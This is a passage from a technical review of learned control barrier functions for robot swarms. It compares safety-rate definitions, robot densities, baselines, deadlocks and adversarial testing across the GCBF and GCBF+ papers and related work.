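A guarantee about sampled states is weaker than one about runs, because a run passes through many states. If 0.1% of states violate the barrier condition and each step's state were drawn independently from the sampled distribution, a run of 500 steps would have about a 39% chance of including a violation. In practice, the policy may steer robots towards or away from the violating states. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) is about conformal guarantees for barrier controllers whose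 policy is updated repeatedly, the setting where the 2021 argument has a gap.

### Fitting a certificate to sampled constraints

Conformal prediction needs data that was not used in training. *Scenario optimization* gives a guarantee from the same samples used to fit the certificate, if the fitting problem is convex. With d adjustable parameters and n sampled constraints, the probability that a new constraint fails shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n.

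Training a whole neural network is a nonconvex problem. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) avoids this problem in two stages. It first trains a certificate and a controller by any method, such as penalties on sampled states. It then keeps most of the certificate fixed and adjusts the few remaining parameters with a linear program, whose solution must satisfy every sampled constraint exactly.

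For example, a function with 65 fitted parameters needs about 8,500 samples to guarantee, at 99% confidence, that at most 1% of new constraints fail. A function fixed in advance would need only 459 samples, all without violations, for the same guarantee. The fitted function needs more because the same data is used to fit and certify it.

A small set of states may still violate the constraints. The certificate is meant to give a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely, but that bound holds only if those states satisfy the constraints too. *Training with Hard Constraints* therefore presents the statistical method as a way to handle high-dimensional systems while accepting a small chance of violation.

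*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) samples trajectories instead of single states. It starts from initial states assumed to be safe and grows the certified region outwards. The result can be quite conservative, and it depends on that assumption.

### Covering the gaps between samples

None of these methods rules out violations between the samples. A *Lipschitz constant* L can, because the function changes by at most L times the distance between two states. Suppose the left side of the barrier condition has L = 1 and is at least 0.02 at every sample. The condition then holds within 0.02 of each sample, so it holds everywhere if every state is that close to a sample.

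*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) estimates Lipschitz constants for the barrier and the dynamics, divides the state space into segments, and checks the barrier condition at random points in each. If the Lipschitz constants are correct and there are enough points, the barrier property holds throughout the state space with a stated confidence. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the random points covered the space.

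The number of samples needed to cover the state space grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For two robots in the plane, with four relative coordinates each scaled to run from 0 to 1, it takes at least 1.3 million samples to put every state within 0.02 of one. For a robot with eight neighbours and 32 relative coordinates, it takes at least 5 × 10⁵⁹. Boffi and colleagues found similar exponential growth when they turned their statistical bound into a guarantee for the whole state space, and they say it is unavoidable without further assumptions about the system.

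One such assumption is that the system is made of small parts that can be certified separately. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Lipschitz-based methods that combine the parts' certificates into a safety guarantee for a whole network, where the only uncertainty left is again the confidence level. But in a moving swarm, the connections between parts change whenever a robot enters or leaves another's sensing range. The survey lists networks with unknown and changing connections as an open problem.

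## Simulations with more robots than were trained on

Simulating a thousand robots is the most direct way to test whether a policy trained on eight works for a thousand. Qin and colleagues did this in 2021, and the GCBF and GCBF+ papers followed. All three papers report high safety rates, but they define the rate differently and use very different robot densities. Either choice can change the safety rate more than the number of robots does.

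### From eight robots to 1,024

In the tests, Qin and colleagues gave each robot beyond the original eight a copy of the trained networks. They enlarged the environment as they added robots to keep the overall density similar. They stopped at 1,024 because their laptop could not simulate more. The ground robots had to drive to random goals, escape from predators or follow nested rings. The drones had to fly between random points in a maze or a tunnel, which could differ from the environment they had trained in.

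Qin and colleagues compared their 2021 method with others only up to 32 robots, so there is no comparison for its results at 1,024. The other methods were two reinforcement learning methods (MADDPG and PIC), a method that switches from a learned policy to a safe one when necessary (MAMPS) and, for drones, a planner called S2M2. At 32 robots, the learned barriers still had a high safety rate and the other methods did much worse, even though MADDPG and PIC had a thousand times as many training samples. Qin and colleagues also considered an earlier hand-written barrier for drones, but estimated that it would take 36 seconds per step for 32 drones, or 70 hours for a run of 7,000 steps, compared with about 200 seconds for the learned policy.

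The most detailed figures come from an experiment on the run-time correction, which adjusts controls that violate the learned barrier condition. The safety rate here is the share of time steps a robot spends at a safe distance from the others, averaged over all robots.

| Environment | Drones | Rate without correction | Rate with correction | Share of steps corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 8 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 9.6% |
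| Maze | 32 | 0.9869 | 0.9987 | 14.2% |
| Maze | 1,024 | 0.9741 | 0.9956 | 16.6% |
| Tunnel | 8 | 0.9992 | 0.9998 | 7.3% |
| Tunnel | 32 | 0.9866 | 0.9988 | 12.7% |
| Tunnel | 1,024 | 0.9727 | 0.9946 | 14.9% |

With 1,024 drones, the correction cuts the time in danger about sixfold in the maze and fivefold in the tunnel. Without it, an average of 27 drones in the maze would be too close to another drone at any moment.

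The last column also shows that even with eight drones, the number used in training, the policy violated the learned barrier condition in 7% to 10% of steps. Most of these violations were harmless, since the drones were almost never in danger even without the correction. But with a verified certificate for this policy, no steps would have needed correction.

Without the correction, most of the decline in safety happens as the swarm first grows. In the maze, the time in danger rises from 0.01% to 1.3% between 8 and 32 drones, then only doubles between 32 and 1,024. The share of corrected steps also levels off. This is roughly what one would expect at constant density, because once the environment is much larger than the sensing radius, additional robots are too far away to change a typical neighbourhood.

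In the GCBF experiments, the correction mattered less. With 16 robots, Zhang and colleagues measured a safety rate of 1.0 without it. With 64, the correction raised the rate from 0.977 to 0.984, so about 1.0 robots collided per run instead of 1.5. The two results are hard to compare because a correction that separates two robots sooner reduces the time they spend in danger but not the number of robots that have collided.

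### Two different safety rates

A rate of 0.9956 at 1,024 drones means an average of 0.0044 × 1,024, or about 4.5 drones, are in the danger zone at any moment. Two drones that are too close both count, so this is roughly two close pairs. Some of these pairs may be near misses, since the danger zone begins at a distance equal to the diagonal of the robot's bounding box, and two boxes that far apart need not touch.

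The rate does not determine how many drones ever enter the danger zone. Over a run of 7,000 steps, it amounts to an average of 31 steps there per drone. That average could come from four or five drones staying too close together for the entire run, or from all 1,024 being too close to a neighbour for 31 steps each.

The GCBF and GCBF+ papers use a stricter measure, in which a robot is safe only if it never collides during the whole run. Zhang and colleagues report a safety rate of over 80% for GCBF+ with more than 1,000 robots. At exactly 80%, about 205 of 1,024 robots would collide at least once.

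This is not necessarily worse than 0.9956, because the two rates are defined differently. If 205 robots collided in a GCBF+ run and each was in contact for 20 of the 4,096 steps, the run's safety rate would be 0.999 by the 2021 definition. Without knowing how long the robots were in contact, nobody can convert one rate into the other or say which method was safer.

In the GCBF paper, Zhang and colleagues call the share of collision-free states "slightly misleading" as a measure of safety. They were criticising Yu and colleagues' work on admissible actions, but the objection applies equally to the 2021 rate. The weakness of a rate per robot is that it falls as runs get longer. If a robot has a constant 1% risk of a first collision per minute, the rate is 99% after one minute and 90% after ten, although the policy is equally good throughout.

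Both rates are averages over robots, so they don't give the chance that the whole swarm stays safe. If one pair of robots collides in every run, the GCBF+ rate for 1,024 robots is 0.998, yet no run is free of collisions. If one pair collides in one run out of 100, the rate is 0.99998. Estimating the chance of a collision-free run requires a count of such runs, which the papers don't report. The averages are enough to show that the whole swarm stayed safe only when they are exactly 1, as they were for GCBF with 16 and 32 simulated Crazyflies, a type of small quadrotor.

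The simulated GCBF+ robots also keep moving after a collision, as if they had passed through each other. Two real drones that touch may fall or drift into the path of others. The simulation leaves out these secondary collisions, so a real swarm could lose more robots than the safety rate indicates. But robots that drop out after a crash would leave more room for the rest.

### Separating density from distance

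The GCBF experiments are better designed for studying team size, because they vary density and travel distance separately. Zhang and colleagues trained on 16 robots and tested three robot models: double integrators, Dubins cars and a simplified drone. Each result is an average over 16 random starts for each of three trained policies. They used three set-ups without obstacles:

- a fixed area, 32 by 32 for cars and a cube of side 16 for drones, with up to 1,024 cars or 4,096 drones,
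- an area that grows with the team, from 8 by 8 for 16 cars to 64 by 64 for 1,024,
- the same growing area, with every goal at most 4 units from the start.

In the third set-up, which limits both density and distance, the success rate hardly changed with team size. The lowest rates were 97.1% for double integrators, 99.7% for Dubins cars and 99.5% for drones. This is the best evidence in the three papers that a larger team does not in itself make the task harder for a local policy.

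In the first two set-ups, the cars' success rate fell as the team grew, though GCBF kept it above 50% with more than 1,000 robots. Density was constant in the second set-up, so it cannot explain the decline there. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to longer journeys, on which each robot meets more of the others. The average distance between two random points in a square is 0.52 times its side, so the average journey grows from 4.2 units to 33.

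Longer journeys can account for a large decline even if the risk per unit of distance stays the same. If 2.9% of double integrators fail on a journey of 4 units, about 22% fail on a journey of 33 units at that constant risk. The 2021 safety rate would not show this effect because it is an average over time.

The drones' success rate was almost the same for every team size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drones have more room to avoid each other in three dimensions, and a short calculation supports this. At the highest densities in the fixed-area tests, there is one car per unit of area and one drone per unit of volume. A car driving straight ahead sweeps a strip 0.2 wide, so it would hit a stationary car about every 5 units. A drone sweeps a tube with a cross-section of 0.031, so it would hit another drone about every 32 units. The 4,096 drones in their cube therefore have an easier task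 than the 1,024 cars in their square.

### Neighbours at the start of a run

For GCBF+, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of robots from 8 to 1,024 in a fixed area without obstacles, so larger teams were also denser. They used five robot models: a single integrator (whose control input is its velocity), a double integrator, a Dubins car, a linear drone and a detailed Crazyflie model. They averaged the results over 96 runs, with 32 random starts for each of three trained policies.

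The expected number of other robots within range at a random start measures how crowded these tests are. Ignoring the edges of the area, it is

(N − 1) · πR² / l² in the plane, and (N − 1) · (4/3)πR³ / l³ in space,

where N is the number of robots, l is the side of the square or cube and R is the sensing radius, 0.5 in all these experiments.

| Scene | Robots | Side of the area | Expected neighbours |
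|---|---|---|---|
| Planar training | 8 | 4 | 0.34 |
| Double integrators with obstacles | 1,024 | 32 | 0.8 |
| Dubins cars, dense test | 1,024 | 16 | 3.1 |
| Single and double integrators, dense test | 1,024 | 8 | 12.6 |
| Drone training | 8 | 2 | 0.46 |
| Linear drones with obstacles | 1,024 | 12 | 0.31 |
| Both drone models, dense test | 1,024 | 4 | 8.4 |

GCBF+ had a success rate above 98% with 1,024 robots and 128 obstacles. For double integrators, this test took place in the 32 by 32 area, where a robot starts with about 0.8 neighbours, a little over twice the training figure. The obstacles were only a quarter as dense as in training, which had eight in a 4 by 4 area. The success rate was also above 98% in a second test, with 256 robots and 128 obstacles in a 16 by 16 area. This test may well have been harder, because the robots were as dense as in the larger test and the obstacles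 were four times denser.

For the linear drones, the tests with obstacles were sparser than training. The cube of side 12 has about 60% of the robot density and 7% of the obstacle density used in training. A high success rate there shows that the policy keeps working over longer distances and with more robots, but not that it can avoid collisions in crowded spaces.

At a success rate of 98%, up to 20 of 1,024 robots collide or do not arrive, but the rate does not distinguish between these failures. A run with 20 failures could have anywhere from no collisions, if all 20 robots got stuck, to about ten, if they all collided.

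If the numbers of neighbours in the 8 by 8 area follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 12.6, about 93% of the 1,024 robots start with eight or more. This could not have happened in training, because a robot in a team of eight has at most seven neighbours. In the 32 by 32 area, only about one run in 550 starts with any robot that has eight or more.

The results are weaker in the dense tests, as expected, though GCBF+ kept the safety rate above 80% throughout. For the two nonlinear models, the Dubins car and the Crazyflie, Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of over 55%, compared with less than 10% for the older GCBF. These lower figures are better evidence of generalization than the 98%, because the policy was not trained in such dense crowds.

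Density does not explain all the differences. At 1,024 robots, a Dubins car has a quarter as many neighbours as a double integrator in the dense tests, but Zhang and colleagues report lower success rates for the nonlinear models with every method. The Crazyflie and the linear drone flew in cubes of the same size, so density cannot explain the gap between them either.

The older GCBF's results depend heavily on the test. In the 2023 paper's tests, which limited both density and travel distance, 98.9% of 128 simulated Crazyflies reached their goals without a collision. In the GCBF+ tests, the same method falls below 10%. Those tests go up to a density 256 times as high, but they also impose motor limits and leave out the run-time correction, so density is not the only reason for the drop.

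Random starting positions only roughly predict what happens later, because robots can gather where routes cross or around neighbouring goals. The calculation also ignores how close the neighbours are. But it separates two ways of reaching a thousand robots, adding more space or putting more robots into the same space, and only the second changes what a typical robot senses.

### Where the baselines stop

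The GCBF+ comparisons include more competing methods than the earlier ones, but not at every team size. They test the centralized hand-written CBF-QP with at most 32 robots because it solves for the whole team at once, and larger teams exceeded the available computing power. They test up to 256 robots with decentralized CBF-QPs and with *model predictive control* (MPC), in which each robot plans a few steps ahead and assumes that its neighbours keep their present velocity.

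The simulations of these methods stop at 256 robots because one computer had to solve every robot's small program, whereas real robots would each solve their own. A test with 256 robots, 4,096 steps and 32 starts requires solving about 34 million programs, and one with 1,024 robots would require 134 million. The missing results therefore do not show that these methods fail in larger teams.

The cut-offs also limit the densities at which the methods can be compared. In the 8 by 8 area, 32 robots have an average of 0.38 neighbours, hardly more than in GCBF+ training, so the central CBF-QP was never tested at high density. At 256 robots, the average is 3.1. At 1,024 robots, the only remaining competitors are the older GCBF and InforMARL, a reinforcement learning method that also uses graph networks. In the obstacle tests of that size, only InforMARL remains.

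In the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues report that a centralized hand-written CBF-QP had a safety rate of 1.0 with larger teams of 16, 32, 64 and 128 double integrators. But with 128 robots it took 0.244 seconds per step, about eight times the control interval of 0.03 seconds. When they lengthened the interval to 0.25 seconds so that the program could keep up, the safety rate dropped to 0.55. The barrier itself worked well in these tests, and the long wait between commands caused the failure.

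A decentralized version in the same experiment was fast enough, at 1.6 milliseconds per step for 128 robots, but its safety rate fell from 0.945 with 16 robots to 0.550 with 128. Each robot assumed that its neighbours would follow their nominal controllers straight to their goals, which is a poor assumption when they are all trying to avoid one another. Wang and colleagues' method, which splits each inequality between the two robots, does not need this assumption. The GCBF+ paper uses that method for its decentralized baselines.

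### Safety and arrival

The safety rate and reach rate should be read together, because a useless controller can get 100% on either one. A swarm that stays still has a safety rate of 100% if it starts without collisions, but its reach rate is near zero. Robots that ignore each other all reach their goals in these simulations, because they can pass through one another.

InforMARL and MPC keep reach rates near 100% for every robot model, while the reach rate of GCBF+ declines as the area fills up, probably because more robots block one another. But many of the robots that arrive under InforMARL and MPC have collided on the way. The success rate of GCBF+ was higher than that of InforMARL by up to 44 percentage points for Dubins cars and 45 for Crazyflies. For the linear models, Zhang and colleagues report a safety improvement of only about 5%.

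Some hand-written barriers match or exceed GCBF+ on safety. With α(h) = 0.1h, the decentralized CBF-QP has a similar safety rate but a low reach rate for every robot model. Setting α(h) = h lets robots approach each other faster, and more of them collide because the program requires more braking than the motors can deliver.

The barrier from the worked example, which accounts for braking distance, is safer still. Zhang and colleagues tested it on double integrators, with each robot braking fully when its program had no solution, and the safety rate was close to 100%. They suspect that the few remaining collisions came from the discrete time steps, since the proof assumes continuous control. But the robots braked so often that few reached their goals, and the method works only for double integrators. The 2017 controller would be a better choice than GCBF+ for a double-integrator swarm that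 only needs to avoid collisions.

The success rate combines both requirements, so it does not show which one failed. In one GCBF test with 128 Dubins cars and 32 moving obstacles, the success rate was 84%, but the safety rate never fell below 99.12% in that series. About one car collided, and around 20 others did not arrive in time.

When Zhang and colleagues re-ran the 2021 method as a baseline for GCBF, its success rate was close to zero with more than 1,000 robots in the harder tests. For Dubins cars, its safety rate was equal to or higher than GCBF's, and its success rate was low because robots did not reach their goals. For double integrators, it was less safe than GCBF. The baseline executed its learned controller directly, and the paper does not say whether the run-time correction was active, so these results may understate the 2021 method's best performance.

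Training settings affect whether a method fails through collisions or through robots not reaching their goals. InforMARL needs a collision penalty weight between about 1 and 10. With a lower weight the robots collide more often, and with a higher one fewer of them arrive. GCBF+ works over a wider range of settings. With α(h) = αh, its results for double integrators barely changed for α between 0.1 and 10, but the reach rate dropped at 0.01 and the safety rate dropped at 100.

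The number of steps that GCBF+ looks ahead when it labels states has a similar effect. With 4 steps, the safety rate fell. With 64 steps, the safety rate was 100% and the reach rate was 98%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to slower training. Results barely changed between 8 and 32 steps.

Even the reach rate does not measure how long the robots take. In a test with 1,024 double integrators, Zhang and colleagues compared each robot's arrival time with the time it would need under the nominal controller. About 90% arrived within ten times the nominal time. A robot with a nominal time of 10 seconds could therefore take well over a minute and still count as a success.

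## Where the learned barriers fail

The graph barrier theorem rules out collisions as long as its assumptions hold, so every collision in simulation means that at least one assumption failed. The right fix depends on which one, since better labels do not speed up a slow control loop, and a faster loop does not help a robot that was already moving too fast to stop in time.

### Doomed states with a positive barrier

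GCBF's fixed-distance labels push h above zero even in some states where a collision is certain. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues suggest that this makes the robots less safe. GCBF did about as well as GCBF+ with single integrators, which can stop instantly, but its safety rate fell sharply with the other four robot models.

GCBF also imitates the nominal controller, so this comparison changes two things at once. Varying the look-ahead T in GCBF+ changes only the labels, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in safety at T = 4 to poorer labels.

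The worked example shows how much the labels change. Two robots are closing at 1.0 m/s, and each can brake at 1 m/s². They need 25 cm of free space to stop. Even if both brake fully, a short look-ahead misses collisions that happen after it ends:

| Labelling rule | Free space above which the state counts as safe | Doomed states labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| GCBF, fixed distance | 10 cm | 10 to 25 cm |
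| GCBF+, T = 4 (0.12 s) | 10.6 cm | 10.6 to 25 cm |
| GCBF+, T = 8 (0.24 s) | 18.2 cm | 18.2 to 25 cm |
| GCBF+, T = 32 (0.96 s) | 25 cm | none |

At this speed, a look-ahead of four steps gives almost the same labels as GCBF's fixed distance. A look-ahead of eight steps still mislabels some states, yet Zhang and colleagues found little difference between 8 and 32 steps, perhaps because their robots seldom meet head-on at full speed.

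Correct labels do not guarantee a correct h, because the network can still be wrong between samples. If h is too low, the robot is overcautious, but if it is too high, the robot can enter a doomed state. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) addresses this problem in a network that approximates a time margin before collision. The network can err in either direction, so the safety guarantee for the exact margin does not carry over to it. The paper proposes training the network under the constraint that it never exceeds the exact margin, which makes robots somewhat overcautious. The guarantee would hold only if the network satisfied this constraint at every state, including those not sampled in training.

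### Barrier conditions that allow braking too late

With α(h) = αh, a larger α lets robots brake later. GCBF+ became less safe at α = 100. Zhang and colleagues explain that robots may then approach danger too fast for their limited motors to correct.

A large α leaves little room for error, although it would be safe with an exact barrier in continuous time. At a closing speed of 1.0 m/s and with α = 10, the robots have to start braking at 34 cm of free space, 9 cm more than they need to stop. With α = 100, they can wait until 26 cm, which leaves only 1 cm to spare. They cover 3 cm in one control interval of 0.03 seconds, so they can pass the last safe braking point before the next command arrives.

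The training loss has the same weakness. With a time step of 0.03 seconds, and ignoring the small margin γ, it requires h(next) ≥ (1 − 0.03α)·h(now). At α = 10, h must keep at least 70% of its value in each step, but at α = 100 the multiplier is −2, so a fall from 0.1 to −0.2 satisfies the condition. DGPPO became unsafe for the same reason when its equivalent of 0.03α rose above 1. GCBF+ reaches that point at about α = 33, which is consistent with its test results.

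A looser condition also brings more robots together at once. In the three-car experiments in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, all three cars met more often when the factor that limits how fast h can fall was raised to 1.0. At that setting, cars using an exactly computed barrier for each pair collided 2.8 times as often as cars using a single learned barrier for all three. Exact pairwise barriers can all be positive even when three robots can no longer avoid a collision, as in the corridor example.

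### Crowds that training never produced

In most tests, larger teams also mean longer journeys or different obstacles. *Decentralized Safe and Scalable Multi-Agent Control under Limited Actuation* (Zinage, Jha and colleagues, 2024) varied the size of the training team instead. They trained a barrier and a policy for quadrotors with max pooling over the neighbours, and added a backup controller that takes over when the learned policy is about to cause a collision. In a maze with 1,024 robots, the backup controller intervened 280 times when the policy had been trained on four robots, 10 times when it had been trained on eight, and twice when it had been trained on sixteen.

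A robot in a team of four has at most three others around it, so a lack of crowded examples would explain these numbers. But sixteen robots also produce four times as much data per simulation step as four, which could explain them too. With five trials per experiment, the difference between 10 and 2 may be chance, though 280 is hard to attribute to chance.

A planner can create crowds even where there is plenty of space. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares a new planner with the same team's earlier graph-network planner, using 16 robots with the same task. The new planner uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plan step by step. When the robots had to visit goals in a fixed order, groups of robots on nearly the same path averaged 7.7 members with the earlier planner and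 1.1 with the new one. Both planners leave collision avoidance to GCBF+.

In simulations of 32 Dubins cars with different tasks, all using the same GCBF+ controller, the failure rate due to collisions was 10.9% with the diffusion planner and 34.4% with an exact planner that treats each car separately. On a larger map, the safety rate with the diffusion planner was 95% for 32 cars but only 42% for 128. The paper defines success per run, but it reports a success rate of 91.25%, which is impossible if each of the 30 runs either succeeds or fails. Its figures therefore probably count cars, in which case the 42% safety rate means that about 74 of the 128 cars collided.

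Eappen and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues used a map roughly three times the size to get a reasonable safety rate with 128 robots. 128 cars on the smaller map are as dense as 1,152 on the larger one if "size" means side length, or 384 if it means area. Zhang and colleagues report safety rates above 80% with up to 1,024 cars, so density alone probably doesn't explain the 42%. The task is also harder, because each car has to visit several goal regions rather than drive to one point, and cars with overlapping regions keep meeting there.

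### Collisions between time steps

A hand-written barrier has no training error, so it is useful for studying the effect of time steps. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt's braking-distance barrier has a safety theorem, but Zhang and colleagues saw a few collisions with it and suspect that discrete time steps caused them.

In the 2023 GCBF experiments, a control interval of 0.25 seconds made a centralized CBF-QP much less safe. At a closing speed of 1.0 m/s, two robots get 25 cm closer in that time, which is the full distance they need to stop.

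Another possible cause is the choice of barrier. The 2017 proof for the braking mode requires the stricter of the two hand-written barriers, but the formula that Zhang and colleagues give for their baseline is the ordinary one. That barrier is positive for the three robots in the corridor, even though they will collide however short the time step is.

Repeating the failed runs with half the time step would help separate the two explanations. If discretization is the cause, most collisions should disappear, but collisions from corridor states should remain. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test, so the result is weak evidence that discretization caused the collisions.

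The simulator also checks for collisions only at the time steps, so it can miss brief overlaps, but these are very shallow. For robots with a radius of 5 cm and a relative speed of 1 m/s, an overlap that begins and ends between two checks is at most about 1 mm deep.

The time step can also affect GCBF+. Its training accounts for the 0.03-second interval, but not for robots that run the same policy at a lower rate or receive their commands late.

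### Deadlock under a valid barrier

Robots can also satisfy every safety condition and never reach their goals. Suppose a single-integrator robot's nominal controller commands 0.5 m/s towards a goal behind a wide, flat wall. Let h be the robot's distance from the wall in metres and α(h) = h. The CBF-QP then limits its approach speed to h m/s. If the robot starts 0.5 m away, it is 18 cm from the wall after one second and 3 mm after five. The barrier condition holds throughout, so the certificate is correct, but the robot gets stuck in front of the wall.

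If the goal lies slightly to one side, the robot slides along the wall and stops directly opposite the goal. A range of starting positions therefore leads to the same deadlock. A small sideways push is usually enough to get a robot past a round obstacle, or past another round robot it meets head-on.

The optimality conditions of the quadratic program describe the standstill. Zinage and colleagues write its solution as

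u = u_nom − ½ · Σ λ_k p_k,

where u_nom is the nominal control, p_k is the direction in which control k-th constraint limits the robot, and λ_k ≥ 0 is the strength of that constraint. In a deadlock, the sum cancels the nominal control exactly and u is zero. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, call this a force equilibrium, and they found that the complexity of the analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) proves that the deadlocked states lie on the border of the safe set.

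GCBF+ is also prone to deadlock because it learns to imitate a CBF-QP. Zhang and colleagues suspect that deadlocks cause the lower reach rates in dense tests, since their nominal controllers cannot resolve them. InforMARL is trained with a reward for reaching the goal, so it can learn to leave the direct route temporarily.

A deadlock can also make a collision more likely. A GCBF+ test lasts 4,096 steps, or about two minutes for double integrators, and robots that get stuck early spend most of that time at the boundary of the safe set. A small error in h or a late command may push them across that boundary.

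### Ways out of a deadlock

The simplest remedy is to detect the deadlock and change the controls. Grover, Liu and Sycara developed a decentralized algorithm that provably gets the robots to their goals, and demonstrated it in simulation with two and three robots. In *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025), four robots modeled as single integrators try to swap places and stall in the middle under an ordinary barrier controller. A controller that adapts its deadlock resolution to the measured risk gets them moving again. *A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (2025) notes that no algorithm yet avoids deadlock in general.

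Zinage and colleagues adapt momentum from neural network training, where an optimiser keeps part of its previous step to get past shallow minima. Their controller adds momentum when at least one robot's control input is almost zero, then makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier conditions again. They report up to 92% fewer deadlocks than the baselines in the maze with 1,024 robots. The trigger would need to change for robots controlled by acceleration, because their control input is also zero when they cruise at constant speed.

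Making one robot wait can resolve a conflict over a shared passage. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) gives each robot a function that is non-negative while the robot can still brake before the shared region. A pair needs only one of its two functions to be non-negative, so the other robot may go ahead. This is the same as requiring the larger of the two functions to be non-negative, but the larger function has a kink where the two cross, so it cannot serve directly as a smooth barrier function.

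*Foundation Models to the Rescue* (2024) uses a language model or a vision-language model as a high-level planner, but only after the robots get stuck. The team then regroups behind a leader to get around the obstruction. The robots in this study must stay connected to one another, so one stuck robot can hold up the whole team.

These methods change where the robots try to go or which one goes first. They do not correct an h that is positive in a state where a collision can no longer be avoided, and moving robots out of a deadlock may bring them into neighbourhoods unlike those in the training data.

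### How GCBF+ fares in other groups' tests

Zinage and colleagues compare their method with the original GCBF from 2023 but not with GCBF+, which takes input limits into account. They limit linear velocity to 0.2 m/s and report that up to 1,006 of 1,024 robots exceed the input limits under the baselines. This is unsurprising for GCBF, since its training does not include such limits. The paper also does not describe how the baselines were trained. The result confirms GCBF's known weakness with input limits but does not show whether GCBF+ shares it.

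Their own method had no collisions, which they attribute to the backup controller's safety guarantee. That guarantee holds only if the barrier is valid and the backup problem always has a solution. Five collision-free runs show only, with 95% confidence, that the probability of a collision in any one run is below about 45%.

Eappen and colleagues use GCBF+ as the controller under every planner they compare, so their study does not compare it with other controllers. They leave obstacles out of their scaling tests because of "a known limitation of deadlocks when obstacles are present", for which they cite the DGPPO paper. In additional tests with obstacles, the success rate fell only modestly. The 42% safety rate comes from a map without obstacles, so collisions between cars must account for all of the unsafe cases.

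Wang, Shu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*. Their method, HJB-GNN, learns a graph barrier, a policy and a value function V, which estimates the total future cost of reaching the goal. It needs no hand-written nominal controller. They show three scenes, each with four robots and four obstacles in a 2 m × 2 m square. Under GCBF+, one robot deadlocks in each of the first two scenes, and one hits an obstacle in the third. Under HJB-GNN, every robot reaches its goal safely in all three.

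These scenes have twice the training density of both robots and obstacles, but each robot still has at most three others around it. They show that GCBF+ can fail without a large crowd. The three scenes were selected rather than randomly sampled, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails. The collision is a counterexample to the learned certificate only if h was non-negative for all four robots at the start, which the paper does not report.

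For their larger tests, Wang, Shu and colleagues trained on eight robots and eight obstacles, as for GCBF+, and averaged the results over 32 random starts. With 256 and 1,024 robots, GCBF+ got rapidly worse as the number of obstacles grew, while HJB-GNN did better on safety and arrival. Zhang and colleagues had reported a success rate above 98% for GCBF+ with 1,024 double integrators and 128 obstacles. The new scenes may be more crowded, or this training may have produced a worse GCBF+ policy. Zhang and colleagues allowed for such variation by averaging over three trained policies, whereas the new averages cover only different starts. The new tests also include Crazyflies among obstacles, while the original ones used simpler drones.

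Wang, Shu and colleagues blame the failures of GCBF+ on its fixed nominal controller and short planning horizon. However, their formula for the safe control is itself a CBF-QP. It minimises

uᵀRu + ∇V·g·u, subject to the barrier condition,

where R is a matrix of control costs and g describes how the control affects the motion. Completing the square turns this into the distance, weighted by R, between u and −½R⁻¹gᵀ∇Vᵀ. That expression plays the part of the nominal controller, except that training determines V. In front of a flat wall, the pull towards the goal and the push from the barrier can cancel just as before.

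The theorem nevertheless states that every robot reaches its goal. It assumes a smooth optimal value function V that depends only on the robot's own distance and direction to the goal. But a wall in the way makes the same goal harder to reach, so the true optimal value also depends on the wall. The better results must come from the training, because the loss penalises a robot that stands still away from its goal, and the policy network, unlike V, receives the obstacles as input.

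### Searching for failures on purpose

Random starts are an inefficient way to find rare failures. If one start in 10,000 leads to a collision, 96 random runs have about a 1% chance of including one. An adversarial search instead adjusts the start to make the outcome worse. For a fixed policy, it would minimise

J(x₀) = min over all times and pairs of ‖p_i(t) − p_j(t)‖ − 2r, subject to h_i(x₀) ≥ 0 for every robot,

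where x₀ is the starting state of the team and p_i is the position of robot i. A negative J means a collision from a start that the barrier classifies as safe. Without the constraint, the search would mostly return robots that start too close and too fast, which a valid barrier is supposed to exclude.

The search could run as follows:

1. Choose a small group, such as three to thirteen robots, with positions, velocities and goals within the permitted limits.
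2. Simulate the policy and record the smallest distance between any two robots.
3. Change the start in the direction that reduces this distance, and restore the constraint if any h_i has become negative.
4. Repeat from many different starts, and rerun any collision with a shorter time step.

A search for collisions among three double integrators in the plane has 18 numbers to adjust, counting goals, compared with 78 for thirteen. A collision found in a small group also refutes the certificate for larger teams. GCBF+ training already passes gradients through a simulation step, so the same software could supply the direction in step 3. Over hundreds of simulation steps, the gradients may become useless, and then a search that only compares outcomes would work better.

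The search can also minimise the lowest h during the run instead of the distance. If h starts non-negative and later falls below zero, the barrier condition has failed, even if no robots touch. But this search can miss the most dangerous error, an h that stays positive up to the collision. The distance search can find that error because it doesn't rely on h after the start. A third option is to minimise dh/dt + α(h) over single neighbourhoods with h ≥ 0. This needs no long simulation, but the neighbourhood must extend far enough to determine the neighbours' controls.

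Some starting states are worth testing without any optimisation. One is a ring of robots that swap places, so that they all meet in the middle. Another is the corridor state, which tests whether h accounts for three robots at once. A tightly packed grid and two robots that first sense each other at top speed are also worth testing. Random sampling almost never produces exact symmetry, so shifting each starting state slightly at random would show whether a failure depends on the symmetry.

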